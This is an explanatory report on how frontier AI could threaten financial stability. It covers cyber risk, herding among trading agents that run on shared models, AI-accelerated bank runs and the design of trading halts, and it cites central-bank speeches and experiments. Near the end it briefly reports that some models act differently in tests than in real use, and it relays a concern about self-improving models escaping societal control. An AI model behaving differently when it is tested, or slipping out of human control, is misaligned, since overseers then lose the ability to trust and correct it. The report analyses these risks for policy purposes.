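The ESRB adopted its warning on 25 June and published it on 7 July. It had just raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe", according to its press release, *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). The ESRB described attacks that hit several firms at once, spread through shared suppliers or widely used open-source software, and end in a loss of confidence in the financial system.

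It also warned that a large number of newly found software flaws could lead banks to test patches less before installing them. If they all installed the same faulty patch, their systems could fail at the same time, even without an attacker.

The ESRB was also concerned about inequality between firms, because the weakest firm in a chain can endanger the rest. It wanted the EU to have timely access to new frontier models, and warned that giving access only to certain firms or countries would fragment the EU's financial market.

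The warning rests on evidence of what frontier models can do and how closely financial firms depend on one another, both of which are well established. But it includes no estimate of how likely a systemic attack is or how far one would spread, so "severe" is a judgement that outsiders can't check. It also covers only cyber risk, not risks from trading or withdrawals.

The Bank of England's July stability report also found that advances in AI since December had increased the risks from cyber and operational weaknesses, according to a summary by UK Finance (2026), a trade association for banks. Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, argued in *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, that authorities should treat simultaneous disruption at several firms as more likely than before.

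Breeden asked whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions during an attack, citing a 2022 Ukrainian scheme, "Power Banking", as a model. This could stop the damage early, because customers who can still buy food have less reason to panic. But the bank stepping in would need an up-to-date copy of the other bank's balances. If the attacker had altered those balances, it would pay out the wrong amounts.

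### When trading agents sell together

Suppose several investment funds run agents on the same AI model. A central bank publishes an ambiguous statement, and each agent reads it as bad news for bank shares and sells. There are too few buyers at the current price, so the price falls.

The fall can then cause more selling. A fund that buys €400 million of shares with €100 million of its own money loses 40% of that money if prices drop by 10%. Its lenders may demand more cash, which it has to raise by selling shares. The other agents treat the price drop as further bad news and sell again. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report July 2026* found a significant rise in hedge funds' borrowing in share markets, so forced selling of this kind could now be larger.

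Something like this has happened before without AI agents. In August 2007 several computer-driven hedge funds with similar holdings lost heavily within days, probably because one of them had to sell in a hurry. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a large automated sell order helped push American share indices down by 5–6% within minutes, before they rebounded. These cases show that similar strategies and fast automated selling can be dangerous, but not whether language models would make matters worse.

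Breeden said trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks, such as research, but that this could change quickly. An agent that summarises company reports can still influence what people buy, but they can disagree with the summary.

Lagarde raised the same danger in *Where AI risks meet* (2026), a speech to an ESRB conference that the ECB dates to 1 October. The Brussels Times reported her concern that firms relying on similar models could react in the same way. Anadolu Ajansı's *ECB Başkanı Christine Lagarde’dan yapay zeka uyarısı* adds that she said AI agents acting without human oversight could magnify market shocks and distort prices. Reports of the speech cite adoption figures in support, including a survey in which seven in ten EU securities firms expected to invest more in AI. These figures show that AI is spreading, but not that firms will react alike, since firms that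 buy the same model may still give it different data and instructions.

The Bank of England has begun to study this more directly. In April it rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, and said its tests would focus on herding that could amplify sell-offs, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). In June the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) announced *Project Logos* (2026) with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project puts agents based on language models in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. The partners also plan to compare these agents with traders that follow fixed rules, find out what makes the agents act alike, and try ways of changing their behaviour. The project was still under way when the BIS last updated its page.

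### A hypothetical with ten trading firms

Suppose ten firms each have a 10% chance of receiving a signal to sell on a given day. If each firm uses its own model and the signals are independent, the chance that all ten sell is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model and receive the same signal, the chance is one in ten. In both cases, an average of one firm sells per day.

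| Firms that sell | Ten independent signals | One shared signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35% | 90% |
| One or two | 58% | 0% |
| Three to nine | 7% | 0% |
| All ten | One in ten billion | 10% |

A market with one shared model has no sellers on 90% of days, compared with 35% when the models are independent. A supervisor who looked only at ordinary days would think the shared model had made the market safer.

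Even a little variety helps. If five firms used one model and the other five used an unrelated one, the chance of all ten selling would fall from 10% to 1%. With three unrelated models, it would be 0.1%. But two products with different names may run on the same model, or on models trained on much the same data, so counting brands would overstate the variety.

The example exaggerates the contrast, because human traders are not independent either. They read the same news, went to the same universities and worry about doing worse than their rivals. The useful comparison is between AI agents and the people they replace, and either group could turn out to act more alike. The example also leaves out the size of each sale and the number of buyers. Ten small funds selling together might barely move the price of a large company's shares.

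### Why AI might steady markets

Some experimental evidence suggests that AI agents herd less than people. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) describes experiments in which language models traded in a simulated market. Compared with human traders, the models relied more on what an asset was worth and less on rules of thumb, and they did not produce the large price bubbles that people do. Such an agent might buy when frightened people push a price too low, which would slow the fall.

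Other laboratory tests have found that AI agents tend to rely on their own information rather than follow the crowd. But researchers could also make them herd by telling them to maximise profit, which is roughly what a fund would tell its agent to do. Models in simulated markets have followed their instructions even when doing so lost money. If a hundred funds tell their agents to sell after a 5% fall, the agents' tendency not to herd won't prevent them from all selling at once.

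The models' written strategies in the 2025 experiments also varied less than people's did. This is harmless while the models value an asset correctly, but if they share a mistake, they may all trade on it at once, with fewer traders who think differently to take the other side.

A simulated market is also much simpler than a real one. An experiment with a few agents and one asset can't show what would happen if lenders demanded cash from hundreds of funds at once. The experiments give good reason to doubt that AI agents must make markets less stable, but they are weak evidence that AI agents will make markets calmer.

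Central banks could also use AI to steady markets. Breeden suggested building a "digital twin" of the financial system, a simulation that would let officials see how firms affect one another. It could show that several funds depend on the same model before they all try to sell, but only if the funds tell officials which models they use.

### When agents withdraw deposits

A bank run can begin with a true report, a false rumour or a falling share price. As customers withdraw money, the bank runs out of cash and has to borrow or sell assets, perhaps at a loss. News of a loss leads more customers to withdraw. AI agents could shorten each step because they can watch for news all night and aren't delayed by queues or forgotten passwords.

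People can already run on a bank very quickly. On 9 March 2023 customers of Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender, used phones and ordinary online banking to withdraw $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits. They had asked to withdraw another $100 billion by the next morning, when regulators closed the bank. Many of the customers were technology companies whose owners and investors talked to one another, and most of their deposits exceeded the insurance limit.

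On 16 November 2026 Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned that AI agents could speed up bank runs further by moving deposits faster than banks can respond, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). This is plausible, but it depends on customers letting agents move their savings. Breeden said in June that consumers and merchants had so far used agents mainly for recommendations, and that people still made the final payment.

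Suppose a bank has €50 billion of deposits and €10 billion of cash. If worried customers withdraw €1 billion an hour, the cash lasts ten hours, which gives managers time to call the central bank and explain the problem. But if AI agents control a quarter of the deposits, or €12.5 billion, and all move the money within five minutes, the bank runs out of cash before its managers can meet. It would survive if it had already arranged to borrow €5 billion from the central bank and pledged bonds as security. Banks that could face faster runs therefore need to arrange more of their emergency funding in advance.

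Agents could also weaken a bank in normal times. Many people wouldn't change banks to earn an extra 0.25% on €10,000, which is €25 a year, but an agent might switch banks every week for gains that small. Banks would then have to pay more to keep deposits or hold more cash to cover withdrawals, and either would reduce their profits.

But an agent may also be less likely than a person to withdraw money needlessly. It can check whether deposit insurance covers the whole balance, which many people don't know, and leave the money in place if it does. It could also divide a large sum among several banks in advance so that each part stays under the limit. Whether agents make runs more likely therefore depends partly on what customers tell them. Large numbers of agents told to "move my savings at the first sign of trouble" would be dangerous, and an attacker could set off thousands of them with one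 convincing fake news story.

### Falling AI shares are a separate risk

Central banks' warnings often combine the risk that AI systems fail with the risk that investors have paid too much for AI companies. Overvaluation could cause a crash even if every model worked as intended. Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund treated the two risks separately in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (2026). He first discussed whether the rapid rise in the value of AI companies was a source of systemic risk, and then how AI was changing finance.

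The Bank of England's July report noted that a small group of AI-related companies had driven part of the rise in share prices. *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant* (Ingham, 2026) reported that the Financial Policy Committee based its September warning on a combination of threats, including AI and renewed conflict in the Middle East. The Bank had also highlighted $450 billion of AI-related debt. This is evidence of a more fragile financial system, but it gives little indication of whether trading agents would herd.

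The risks could still occur together, because a sharp fall in AI shares might make similar trading agents sell at the same time and would hurt the companies that banks rely on for their models.

### Who would halt a market, and on what signal

In her June speech, Breeden asked whether markets need "guardrails", similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a crash. She listed this among questions that simulations could explore. Seers (2026), writing for Reuters, described such halts as "under consideration", which makes them sound closer to a policy than Breeden's words do.

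Bailey's "kill switch" is even less definite, and none of the coverage cited here describes a plan for stopping the stock market. The phrase comes from the headline of Popowicz's report, and the passages that other journalists quoted from Bailey's article of 30 September don't contain it. Ingham reported that Bailey called for "rigorous model testing" before and after release, so that "intervention is both possible and effective". Formal regulation might follow, but he didn't think it was the right place to start. He was mainly concerned about AI models that improve themselves in a "closed loop" and become hard for society to control. *Bailey calls for greater AI testing as risks to economy rise* (Lyon, 2026) likewise describes a call for regulators and policymakers to agree on how to test such models and intervene in them.

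Trading halts already exist for ordinary crashes. American share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. It stops for the rest of the day at 20%. Exchanges used the 7% halt four times in March 2020. UK and EU exchanges mainly pause trading in individual securities. A halt designed for AI would add little to these rules unless it had a different trigger.

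| Who might order the halt | What they could act on | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An exchange, automatically | A fall in prices beyond a set limit | It can't tell a faulty model from bad news |
| A regulator | Similar orders from many firms in several markets | Officials need time to decide, and rarely know which models firms use |
| A trading firm | Odd behaviour by its own agents | It can't see whether other firms' agents are doing the same |
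| An AI developer | A fault in its model | Switching the model off would also stop customers outside finance |

Of these, only an exchange could reliably act within seconds. In the 2010 flash crash, an automatic five-second pause in trading of an important futures contract gave buyers time to return, and the contract's price soon began to recover. That is encouraging, but the pause worked partly because people and firms were willing to buy once they had a moment to assess the market.

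A trading halt can also make a panic worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Investors appear to have rushed to sell before trading stopped. The rule shut the market twice in its first four trading days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading. The authorities then suspended the rule. AI agents that factored in such thresholds might sell even faster.

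Halting only the AI agents could deepen a fall in prices, because agents buy as well as sell. Suppose a market has 600 orders to sell and 500 to buy, and agents placed 300 of the sell orders and 350 of the buy orders. Without the agents, 300 sell orders and 150 buy orders would remain, and the price would probably fall further. Stopping an agent halfway through a pair of linked trades could also leave its owner with a large loss.

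Any trading halt keeps some people from getting cash they need. A fund that can't sell shares to meet its lenders' demands may sell bonds instead, which spreads the trouble to another market. Trading may also continue abroad, and a halt in London would do little if the same shares kept falling in New York. Bailey told the G20 group of large economies in August that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*).

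During a 15-minute trading halt, people can check whether a rumour is true, but an AI agent that restarts with the same model, data and instructions may sell again when the market reopens. For the halt to help, firms would need staff who can change those instructions or take over the trading within those 15 minutes.

Testing models beforehand, as Bailey proposed, could prevent some of these crashes. But a model that trades sensibly on its own may still cause trouble when a hundred copies trade with one another, so regulators would have to test models in groups. Breeden also pointed to evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real situations. Agents may therefore act differently in a real crash than in a simulated one, and exchanges would still need a way to halt trading when the tests have missed something.
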